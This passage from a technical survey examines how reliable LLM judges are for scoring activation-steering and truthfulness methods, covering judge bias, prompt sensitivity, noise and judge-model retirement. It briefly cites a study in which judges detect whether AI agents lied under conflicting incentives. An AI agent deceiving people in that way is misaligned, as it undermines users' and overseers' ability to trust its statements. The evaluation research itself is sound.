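A judge's preference for its own style could most inflate the scores of LoRA and LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that edits activations, because both learn to reproduce the judge's writing. It could also inflate DiffMean's scores, though less obviously. GPT-4o-mini wrote DiffMean's examples with the concept, while the Gemma model that Wu and colleagues later steered wrote the examples without it. The difference between the two sets' average activations therefore mixes "contains the concept" with "reads like GPT-4o-mini", and steering along it could add some of both.

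Prompting scored highest without training on any of this text, and the supervised steering vector scored lowest despite training on all of it, so leakage did not determine the ranking. It could still have widened fine-tuning's lead over sparse autoencoders.

*MetaSteer* reports two measures of agreement between its judges, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. Alpha falls when one judge consistently scores higher than the others, but the intraclass correlation it reports does not. For LoRA the two are almost equal, at 0.83 and 0.85, so GPT-4o-mini can't have scored LoRA much higher than Google's and Anthropic's judges did. For prompting they are further apart, at 0.65 and 0.79. These figures are evidence against strong leakage in AxBench, but they cover only one layer of the smaller Gemma, and the three judges could all favour GPT-like prose.

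A crossed experiment would test whether judges favor methods trained on data they wrote. Two models would each write a set of training data, and each would judge the methods trained on both sets. If LoRA's lead over the sparse autoencoder were larger when the same model wrote the data and judged the outputs, the extra lead would be leakage. Blind human ratings of each method would show whether the two judges shared a bias, which swapping them could not reveal.

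### How large a gap could style explain?

Defenders of judged results can argue that a judge's preference for a style might move a score by a few points but could hardly produce the largest published gaps. We can use the algebra to work out to what extent this is true.

ITI raised Alpaca's judged truthfulness from 32.7% to 66.6%. For judge error alone to explain this increase, with the true rate fixed at 25% and the hit rate at 90%, the judge's false-positive rate would have had to rise from about 14% to 59%. That is possible, since GPT-4 Turbo accepted incomplete answers at a similar rate, but Alpaca's true answers were informative, so a wholesale shift to vagueness is unlikely. Compared with expert ratings, the judge overstated adaptive activation steering's gain on LLaMA by about ten points. An error of that size would wipe out a five-point gain but would still leave ITI with a gain of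 24 points.

On AxBench's scale, one misjudged rating can raise a response's overall score from 0 to 1.5. This happens when the judge wrongly gives a concept score of 1 instead of 0 to a response with full marks for relevance and fluency. The last column below shows how many responses would need this error, always in the same method's favour, to produce each gap if the methods were actually equal.

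| Comparison in AxBench | Gap | Responses misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting over sparse autoencoder | 0.729 | 49% |
| LoRA over sparse autoencoder | 0.450 | 30% |
| ReFT-r1 over sparse autoencoder | 0.378 | 25% |
| Prompting over LoReFT | 0.153 | 10% |
| DiffMean over sparse autoencoder | 0.074 | 5% |

For 16% of texts, Macocco and colleagues' judge disagreed with people about whether a concept was present. This is only a rough guide, because they used a different judge and easier concepts. At that rate, the first three gaps would remain even if every disagreement favoured the winner, but the last two might not. Using the same model to write the data and judge the outputs could also have inflated some leads, including DiffMean's small one.

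One weakness of the reply is that style bias may grow with the effect. A stronger intervention usually changes the writing more, so the largest measured effects may also carry the largest errors. The reply also doesn't help when two methods score nearly the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that in a near-tie, even a modest bias left after correction can point to the wrong winner. HyperSteer leads prompting by 0.014 on the settings they share, and misjudging fewer than one response in a hundred would be enough to produce that lead.

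## Do the results survive a different judge or a reworded prompt?

The easiest way to check a judged result is to score the same outputs again with another judge or another prompt, because any change must come from the scoring. This check can measure agreement at two levels. Item-level agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same output. Method-level agreement is whether their verdicts favor the same intervention on average, and by a similar amount. High agreement at one level does not guarantee high agreement at the other.

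### A controlled retest of truthfulness methods

ITI roughly doubled Alpaca's combined score on TruthfulQA, but Alpaca started at 32.5%, and newer chat models start far higher. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* examines how much such methods still help. It covers 15 methods and five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. The methods include ITI, DoLa, contrastive decoding, changes to the sampling settings, trained adapters, and prompts that ask the model to reason or to revise its answer. Sun, who wrote the study, looked most closely at TRACE-LD, an adapter with 2.3 million parameters that adjusts the model's next-token scores. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

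Sun applied six controls, each aimed at a different source of false gains.

| Control | What Sun did | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Outside training data | Trained adapters on 512 examples from another benchmark, HaluEval | Learning the test's own answers |
| Several judges | Used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-235B, with three prompt variants | One judge's bias |
| Simple baselines | Varied the sampling settings | Crediting a method with a gain that costs nothing |
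| Matched subsets | Compared answers of similar length, and answers that were not refusals | Changes in style or caution |
| Bootstrap intervals | Resampled the results 10,000 times | Mistaking noise for a gain |
| Repeated seeds | Ran three evaluations, which varied by about 1.3 points | Underestimating the noise |

On 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B rated 59% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's greedy answers both truthful and informative. The figure was 60% with TRACE-LD, 58% with the best version of DoLa and 56% with the best version of ITI. Changing only the temperature, from 0 to 0.3, gave 61%. TRACE-LD's one-point gain fell to 0.5 points on answers of matched length and became a loss of 2.2 points when Sun left out refusals.

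None of these differences is strong evidence on its own. On all 817 questions, TRACE-LD scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +1.1. It did better on 72 questions and worse on 88, so the verdict changed on about a fifth of the 817. At that rate, a comparison on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its own answer, gained 12.0 points on the small sample but 3.1 on the full benchmark, where the gain was still statistically significant.

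Sun reports in the summary that a 7.5-point gain became a 2.0-point loss under strict controls, and attributes much of the change to training on TruthfulQA questions. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The 7.5-point gain came from an adapter whose training data overlapped with 27% of the benchmark, but in a separate experiment with the same overlap, the adapter lost 1.5 points.

### One adapter, three results

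The clearest evidence about judges comes from a table in which Sun scored the same greedy and TRACE-LD answers in three ways.

| Judge and prompt | Greedy | TRACE-LD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt with a rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

With only 100 questions, sampling noise could explain the first two differences and the gap between them. The third difference, a 21-point loss, is too large for that. It would be about 2.4 standard errors from zero even if Qwen's verdicts on the two sets of answers matched on as few questions as the totals allow. Qwen must have penalized something in the TRACE-LD answers that Llama did not.

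The table contains no human ratings, so it can't show which judge was right. Llama's role as the main judge is no reason to trust it more. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by chance-corrected agreement with reference labels, Llama-3.3-70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers. The judges in the table may have disagreed because of phrasing. TRACE-LD changed about 15% of the tokens, and more than half of the changes were to function words such as "the" or "of", so the two sets of answers may have differed in wording as much as in fact.

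The rubric also raised both scores. In Sun's table, the greedy score rises by 24 points and the TRACE-LD score by 20, although the text puts the effect of prompt wording at 7 points. Comparing a greedy score from one prompt with a TRACE-LD score from the other would show a gain of 21 points or a loss of 23, depending on which score came from the rubric prompt.

The three-way comparison covers only TRACE-LD. In the same study, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its score by about 12 points, but the table does not show whether that gain would hold under Qwen-235B.

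### Nine steering methods under two judges

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence, at least for its main result. The researchers steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered questions about climate, aiming to increase the emphasis on one of four values, such as social justice or scientific accuracy, without increasing the emphasis on the other three.

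A judge compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a named value more. The net steering effect is the steered answers' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the other values. A net effect of zero means that steering makes answers more opinionated in general but doesn't control which value they stress.

Steering vectors for different values overlap, so steering along one also steers partly along the others. Pan and colleagues correct for this by setting the steering factors to α = G⁻¹w, where w lists the requested emphasis on each value and G holds the dot products between the vectors. They tested four kinds of vector with and without the correction, plus a method that steers each value at a different layer. Two judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, scored all nine methods on the same 50 questions.

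| Source of the steering vectors | Corrected | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (averaged over 1,255 questions) | No | +4.00% | +3.75% |
| Contrast | Yes | +15.25% | +15.42% |
| RepE (main axis of variation) | No | +5.33% | +5.42% |
| RepE | Yes | +6.75% | +7.92% |
| ActAdd (one pair of prompts) | No | −1.67% | +3.67% |
| ActAdd | Yes | +4.00% | +5.83% |
| Probe (a classifier's weights) | No | +1.50% | +8.08% |
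| Probe | Yes | +3.83% | +5.58% |
| Separate layers | – | +2.75% | +0.83% |

The two judges agree almost exactly on the main method, corrected contrast vectors, but uncorrected probe vectors rank eighth under DeepSeek and second under GPT-4o. Correcting the probe vectors raises their score by 2.33 points under DeepSeek and lowers it by 2.50 under GPT-4o.

Across the nine methods, the two columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.81. Without the headline method, the correlation falls to 0.34. The table is therefore good evidence that the headline method is the best of the nine, but weak evidence about how the other eight rank.

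The judges chose the same outcome (steered, unsteered or tie) in only 59.2% of single comparisons, for a kappa of 0.39. A third judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had a similar kappa with DeepSeek, 0.35, but its judgments also showed a large benefit from correcting the contrast vectors. On 200 questions, the gain was 9.5 points with Llama as the judge and 8.1 with DeepSeek.

Pan and colleagues also had people label 240 comparisons. The human majority matched DeepSeek on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. On the target value, people chose the steered answer 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. This supports the headline result, though with fewer than 50 comparisons per method. On the other values, they chose it 14% and 12% of the time, so nearly all of the improvement was on the target. By DeepSeek's win rates, most of the improvement came from reduced spillover. Unlike DeepSeek's rates,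 the human rates don't give half credit for ties, so the two are not fully comparable, but people and the judge may have favoured the same method for different reasons.

### Why averages can agree when single verdicts do not

If a judge is equally lenient towards two methods, its leniency doesn't change the gap between their average scores, and its random errors average out over many outputs. Two judges can therefore disagree about many outputs and still measure nearly the same gap, provided neither is biased towards one method.

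*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering vectors built from different parts of a model's input and output. A second judge was more lenient overall, but the weakest source stayed weakest on every model tested. The three judges in *MetaSteer* also differed mainly in leniency and ranked the steering methods consistently.

The match between 15.25% and 15.42% on the headline method was partly luck, because averaging does not remove all of the noise, and a repeat of the experiment should not be expected to match as closely. For each method, Pan and colleagues' score averages 200 comparisons on the target value and 600 on the others. The judges disagreed on about 41% of comparisons. A disagreement changes a comparison's result by half a win if one judge called a tie, and by a full win if they chose opposite answers. If the disagreements were independent and favoured neither side,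 the two judges' scores for a method would typically differ by 2.6 to 5.2 points. The actual differences range from 0.1 to 6.6 points, with a typical size of 3.0. Noise alone could explain most of them, possibly including the large one for probe vectors.

Which verdicts differ matters as well as how many. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and predicts that the stronger of two texts wins with probability

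1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the difference in strength. If Δ is 0.1, the stronger text should win 52% of the time, and a reversed verdict is hardly evidence of anything. If Δ is 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a reversed verdict can badly distort the ranking. In a simulation, Brocai and Becker gave every judge exactly 60% agreement with human choices but varied where the errors fell. The judges' rankings became much less accurate as the errors moved from close pairs to clear-cut ones.

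Real judges behaved similarly. When the order of two school texts was reversed, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on which was more readable in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally with teachers' ratings, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across six judges and two collections of texts, ranking accuracy correlated more strongly with consistency on clear-cut pairs (0.90) than with overall consistency (0.56). Most of Pan and colleagues' comparisons were probably close, since even the headline method won only 57% of comparisons on the target value.

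Item-level agreement can also be high. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), two judges from different families had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on the individual steered outputs that both scored. The main judge's score was the average of the ratings from 1 to 4, weighted by the probability it gave each one, which preserves distinctions that a whole-number rating would lose. Different steered behaviours may also have been easier to tell apart than small shifts of emphasis in a climate essay.

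### When the averages disagree too

Scoring more outputs cannot remove a judge's preference for one method over another. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how such preferences affect comparisons of ordinary chatbots. Five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 pairs on which a user had already voted. The median kappa between judge and voter was 0.22. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each judge's ranking of the chatbots and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 before collecting the judges' verdicts.

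OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the judge with the lowest correlation, scored Anthropic's models about 0.25 points higher than voters did on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored every other provider's models lower than voters did. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots between which voters had a clear preference. Luna's verdicts showed a statistically significant preference on 14 pairs and matched the voters on seven of those. On the other 16 of the 23, Luna could not reliably reproduce the voters' preference, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Two other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the voters on 22 of the 23 with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor results. Votes also measure what users like, which is not always what is correct.

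The order of two methods' average scores can also change with the judge when the true gap is small. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several personality traits at once, beat an older method called CAA under both judges tested when steering two or three traits. With one trait, the two methods had similar scores and the judges ranked them in opposite orders. The judges' scores for individual outputs correlated at 0.78, so such a reversal can happen even when agreement on individual outputs is not unusually poor.

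Choosing a steering setting often means comparing settings with small score gaps and few outputs each. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) had three judges score the same outputs from 39 combinations of layer and steering strength. The judges largely agreed on which concepts were easy to steer, with Spearman correlations between 0.74 and 0.93. But the same combination scored best with all three judges for only 9 of the 20 concepts. In a benchmark such as AxBench, where the judge's scores determine the steering factor, a new judge could therefore change both which outputs are evaluated and their scores. Rescoring only the outputs from settings selected with the old judge would miss the change in outputs.

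Judges can also appear to agree more closely on how methods rank than they really do if part of the score does not come from a judge. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following complex instructions, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but their agreement on single items was only moderate. A program scored 2,044 items for each model, so that part of each model's score would have been the same under any judge.

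### How much does prompt wording matter?

A judge's verdict can change when the prompt is reworded, but it can also change when the same prompt is run twice. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated these two effects. They gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each prompt unchanged. The effect of rewording is how much lower agreement is between the two wordings than between repeats of the same prompt.

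Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for yes-or-no factual questions based on TruthfulQA statements, and by 18.1 points for ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 to 5 into "high", the drop shrank to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from having more ratings to choose between. The study did not cover AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, where a one-point change can decide whether a response scores above zero.

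The results also suggest that Sun's rubric prompt changed the standard the judge applied and not just the phrasing. On the factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B, one of the 25 judges, never changed its verdict when the prompt was repeated and changed 4.8% of its verdicts when the prompt was reworded. In Sun's table, giving the same judge a new prompt moved the greedy score by 24 points, so at least 24 of 100 verdicts must have changed. The comparison is inexact because Sun's judge had to assess informativeness as well as truth.

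When two methods perform almost equally well, a small change in the prompt's wording can change which one appears to win. Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek directly compare answers from corrected and uncorrected contrast steering on 50 items, chosen so that neither method had an advantage. The corrected answer won 20 times when the prompt asked which answer placed more emphasis on the target value, 24 times when it asked which expressed the value more strongly, and 33 times when it asked which prioritised the value. All three prompts asked only about the target value, on which the two methods had nearly equal win rates in the main experiment (56.8% and 55.2%).

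*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts over repeated trials, using two judges and ten questions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 cases. Averaging repeated runs of one prompt would not have revealed this, because the majority itself depended on the prompt.

### Does a newer or second judge settle the matter?

Upgrading the judge may not resolve these disagreements. Yang and colleagues tested larger versions of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, making 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions on three sets of paired answers. After correction for multiple tests, only two improvements were significant, both from Qwen3's move from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. On the deliberately tricky LLMBar set, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of the changes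 was significant.

Two versions of a judge with similar accuracy can still produce different study results. A new version could correct 50 of the old version's verdicts and get wrong 50 that the old version got right. Its accuracy would be the same, but a steering result would change if the corrections and the new errors affected different methods. Accuracy on a general benchmark is therefore no substitute for rescoring a study's own outputs. This problem is more serious when a provider retires the old judge.

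Running the same judge again adds little. In the audit, errors on LLMBar correlated across repeated runs at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Taking the majority of five runs raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues also combined judges from different families, but these panels were still less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

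Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels for each item. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

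With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of votes is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of items, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. These judges assessed logical relations between sentences, so the exact number of effective votes may differ when judges score steered text.

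Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that they are right when their errors are correlated. Han and Kim found that three judges from different providers all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of this excess probably came from odd choices by voters, since each pair had only one vote. But Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the voters, also reached the same wrong conclusion about one pair of chatbots, where many votes had been averaged. A researcher who checked one against the other would have found no disagreement on any of the 23 pairs of chatbots.

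## What is lost when a judge model is retired or updated?

Researchers can compare two judges only while both still run. When a provider withdraws a judge, nobody can score new text with it or check its published scores by running it again. The judge used for ITI's truthfulness results has been unavailable since January 2024, and OpenAI plans to shut down AxBench's judge in January 2027.

### The end of GPT-judge

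Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-judge from Curie, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI never released for download. Li and colleagues published ITI in June 2023. The next month, on 6 July, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Curie on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The shutdown also removed the models that customers had fine-tuned from Curie, including GPT-judge.

The benchmark's questions, reference answers and human labels were still available, so other groups could train new judges to the same standard. But a judge retrained on the same labels can be just as accurate as GPT-judge and still misjudge different answers, so these groups could not recover GPT-judge's mistakes, which had also shaped every published score.

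OpenAI recommended the newer davinci-002 to replace Curie, but it is now retiring that model too. It stopped new fine-tuning of davinci-002 in October 2024 and set shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for the model and 23 October 2026 for its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to train new models from 6 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to rebuild GPT-judge through the service Lin and colleagues used.

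### The replacement judges

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) recorded that Curie was no longer available by 8 February 2024 and released two replacement judges, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. It trained both from Llama 2 7B, whose weights anyone can download. Like the originals, they are meant only for TruthfulQA's questions.

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, say the Llama 2 truthfulness judge achieves results similar to GPT-judge's. They also compared its verdicts with human true-or-false labels on 400 English answers from four newer models, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. People rated about 61% of the answers true, so if the judge rated the same share true, it agreed with them on about 86% of the answers. That is below GPT-judge's 90–96%, but these answers were probably harder to judge. Three of the four models were instruction-tuned,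 and their answers were often long enough that the raters had to check claims the reference answers didn't cover.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained several judges on Lin and colleagues' data, adding machine translations for some. The best, based on Gemma 2 9B, had a kappa of 0.74 in English, and one based on Llama 3.1 8B had 0.71. With 400 answers, the margin of error on each figure is about 0.07, so these two and the Llama 2 judge are hard to tell apart in English. In Basque, however, the Llama 2 judge's kappa was only 0.20, compared with 0.60 for the other two.

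A judge may favor one model's answers over another's even when the kappas are similar. People rated 73% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers true and 67% of Llama 3 8B's, a gap of six points. The Gemma-based judge rated 84.0% and 66.2% true, a gap of almost 18 points. People rated only 100 answers from each model while the judge scored all 817, so sampling could explain some of the difference. The judge could also overrate Gemma's answers because of their style or because both models belong to the same family.

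*Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) introduces a later pair of judges, based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and reports accuracies of 93% for truthfulness and 94% for informativeness. Ai2's example script reads the judge's written answer, "yes" or "no", whereas the script that Hugging Face user 3244we published with the Llama 3 pair divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The Llama 3 script also loads the judge under one variable name and then calls an undefined one, so it fails unless the user corrects it. Downloadable weights protect a judge from retirement, but a rerun also needs the exact prompt, scoring rule and working code.

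*TruthFlow* (2025), a paper on another truthfulness intervention, replaced fine-tuned judges with GPT-4 after the GPT-3 shutdown. GPT-4 was prompted with TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect reference answers, whereas GPT-judge received only the question and the answer, so the replacement changed the model, the method and the information available for the verdict. A "% true" figure from *TruthFlow* is therefore not on the same scale as one from ITI, even though both come from the same 817 questions.

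GPT-info has proved harder to replace. Every informativeness judge that Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained agreed poorly with people on answers from instruction-tuned models, and many failed to identify a single uninformative answer. Such answers were rare. People rated about 96% of the English answers informative, so a judge that labelled every answer informative would have exceeded the 94% accuracy reported for the Llama 3 judge, though that figure comes from different answers. Because of the poor agreement, Calvo Figueras and colleagues scored informativeness only for base models, which have no instruction tuning. The combined true*informative score therefore lacks a reliable informativeness component for most current chat models.

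### What 93% accuracy leaves open

Suppose the old and new judges are each right on 93% of the same 817 answers. Each then makes about 57 errors. If they are the same 57, the judges never disagree. If none of them overlap, the judges disagree on 114 answers, or 14%. In general, for yes-or-no verdicts,

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the share of answers that both get wrong.

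| Overlap between the judges' errors | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7% | 0% |
| Half | 3.5% | 7% |
| What chance would produce | 0.5% | 13% |
| None | 0% | 14% |

The effect of this disagreement on a study's result depends on which answers the judges' errors favour. If the errors are unrelated and favour neither the steered nor the unsteered answers, the gains the two judges measure on 817 questions will typically differ by less than two points. In the worst case, one judge's errors all favour the steered answers and the other's all favour the unsteered ones. The first judge then overstates the gain by 14 points and the second understates it by 14, so their results differ by 28.

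The worst case is very unlikely, but an accuracy figure cannot rule out milder versions of it. Errors by a judge with 93% accuracy could account for all of the 11.5-point gain that Wang and colleagues measured on LLaMA 2-Chat, but not all of ITI's 34-point gain on Alpaca. To narrow the range of possible error, a researcher would need both judges' verdicts on the same steered and unsteered answers. For GPT-judge, that is possible only where someone saved its verdicts before it was shut down.

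### What a rerun of AxBench's judge requires

A prompted judge has no training of its own, so a researcher with the prompt and access to the same model should be able to repeat the scoring. AxBench shows that "the same model" needs to be specified in much more detail.

Wu and colleagues generated their training data with gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, a snapshot, or fixed version identified by its date. The shorter name gpt-4o-mini is an alias, which the provider can point at a new snapshot at any time. The distinction probably makes no difference here, because a developer's list in *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the alias pointing to the July 2024 snapshot two years after its release.

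The alias gpt-4o is less safe than a dated snapshot name. GPT-4o had snapshots from May, August and November 2024, and the developer's list shows the alias pointing to the August one. A script that used the alias in June 2024 must therefore have reached a different model from the one it reached in 2026, even if its code was unchanged. The run date is the only clue to which snapshot produced scores obtained through such an alias, so readers can't identify the judge if a paper gives neither a snapshot nor a date.

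Wu and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0, so it drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A different token early in the judge's explanation can change the rating that follows, so two runs on identical outputs will give somewhat different scores, even with the same snapshot.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that, in repeated trials with 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 13.3% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 2.8% at temperature zero. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rates were 13.9% and 7.9%.

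A rough calculation shows how much this could change AxBench scores. Suppose each of the three ratings changes between runs 13.3% of the time, independently of the others. About 35% of responses would then have at least one changed rating. Suppose also that the overall score of each such response moves by one point, up or down with equal probability. The average for one concept, over five test responses, would typically move by 0.26 between runs. A method's average over all 500 concepts would move by only about 0.012. AxBench's main ranking should easily survive a rerun, but HyperSteer's lead of 0.014 over prompting might not, and scores for single concepts would often change a lot.

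### Why the same judge can still give different scores

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but does not remove it, as Yorke's reruns showed. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used a judge at temperature zero to compare the meaning of database code before and after translation. The judge's verdict changed on 16.2% of repeated items.

Judges are much more consistent on some tasks. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent lied. Each judge labelled the same 60 dialogues three times. GPT-5.1 gave one inconsistent label and GPT-5.4-mini gave five. The judges worked from the dialogue and a list of relevant facts, which probably left fewer borderline cases than comparing two essays would.

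The causes of this variation are hard to establish from outside the provider. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests tiny rounding differences and the way a provider's servers batch requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found similar variation in judges fixed to one snapshot at temperature zero, and treats its proposed causes as hypotheses because customers cannot observe any of them. A snapshot name does not fully specify a judge, because the provider can change the hardware or software that runs the snapshot without changing its name.

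*Pinned and Still Unstable* also recommends separately reporting two figures that an average flip rate combines: the share of items whose verdict ever changes and how often the verdict flips on those items. GPT-4.1-mini's average flip rate at temperature zero was 7.9%, but all the flips came from 7 of the 29 questions. This implies a flip rate of about 33% on those seven, which is close to guessing. If steering produces more borderline texts, the judge will be noisier on steered outputs, and a noise estimate from unsteered text will be too low.

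### Retirement dates as of December 2026

Many of the results described so far depend on OpenAI models that have been shut down or soon will be. The table gives the dates OpenAI has listed for them, including in earlier notices.

| Judge model | Used by | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | Lin and colleagues, Li and colleagues | 4 January 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 | Turner and colleagues | 23 October 2026 (last version) |
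| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | *TruthFlow*, Thakur and colleagues | 23 October 2026 (last versions) |
| GPT-4o mini | Wu and colleagues, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o | Pan and colleagues | 14 January 2027 (last versions) |
| GPT-4.1 | Yorke | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | 1 April 2027 |

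On 5 December 2026, AxBench's judge still had 40 days left on OpenAI's own service but was already gone from Microsoft's cloud. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum, standard deployments there ended on 31 March 2026 and the remaining types on 1 October.

OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Three months is enough time to rescore saved outputs, but a researcher whose paper came out two years ago may not be watching for the announcement. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but this is unlikely to suit many academic groups.

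OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o mini. Of the judges Han and Kim compared, GPT-6 Luna produced the ranking of chatbots that agreed least with users' votes. OpenAI's recommendation is for all users of GPT-4o mini, few of whom use it as a judge, so it is not evidence that the two models would score steered text alike.

Choosing a recent judge model gives little extra protection against retirement. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, which appeared in August 2026, used GPT-5.1 as its judge only after a careful check against human labels. OpenAI announced the model's retirement less than two months after the paper appeared. The validation cannot be assumed to hold for a newer model, because GPT-5.4-mini failed the same check.

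### How far scores move when the judge is updated

Retirement forces a change of judge, and researchers have measured how large such changes can be by giving successive versions the same texts.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several versions of Claude Opus and Gemini rate the same research papers. With one version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. The older Gemini model accepted 92% and the newer one 29%.

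Rewording the prompt did not close the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. When the prompt included an acceptance rate of about 30% and an instruction to match it, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen of the 24 papers went from accept to reject, and none went the other way. A much shorter system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the request) lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. Across all the prompt variations, each model's acceptance rate moved by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points.

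If a new version of a judge is harsher on everything, subtracting the unsteered score from the steered one only partly cancels the harshness when the scale has a top and a bottom. Suppose an intervention triples the odds that a text passes. If the old judge passes 92% of unaltered texts, the intervention raises the share to 97%, a gain of 5 points. If the new judge passes only 12% of them, the intervention raises the share to 29%, a gain of 17 points. The intervention looks about three times as effective under the new judge, although its real effect is the same.

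A newer version of a judge can be harsher or more lenient than the old one, and it is not always better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer judges on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The researchers had predicted that an update would change a judge's severity but leave its agreement with human graders about the same. Severity changed in all five pairs, in different directions and by different amounts, but agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, also changed in four.

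| Update | Change in agreement (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Sonnet's second update reduced agreement by more than the first had raised it, so a team that upgraded twice ended up with a worse grader of these essays than it started with. Nova's gain was larger than either of Sonnet's changes, which is a good reason not to keep an old judge merely out of caution. A team cannot tell whether an update will help or hurt without testing both versions on its own texts.

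Zhang and Yang separate three ways in which a judge's scale can change. Its origin can move, so that every text scores higher or lower. Its direction can change, so that the judge gives, for example, more weight to relevance and less to style. Its resolution can change, as when Mistral's 3.2 model gave nearly every text the same score. In a steering study, a change in direction can reverse the ranking of two methods if one is better on relevance and the other on style, and a loss of resolution can make every method look equal. The average score alone doesn't reveal either problem.

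Updates can also change which texts receive a score. When Li simulated a silent change by giving the same judge stricter instructions, a content filter prevented it from scoring three of about 1,500 responses. The refusals by Macocco and colleagues' judge suggest that a study of toxic outputs could lose many more.

### Old judges and new answers

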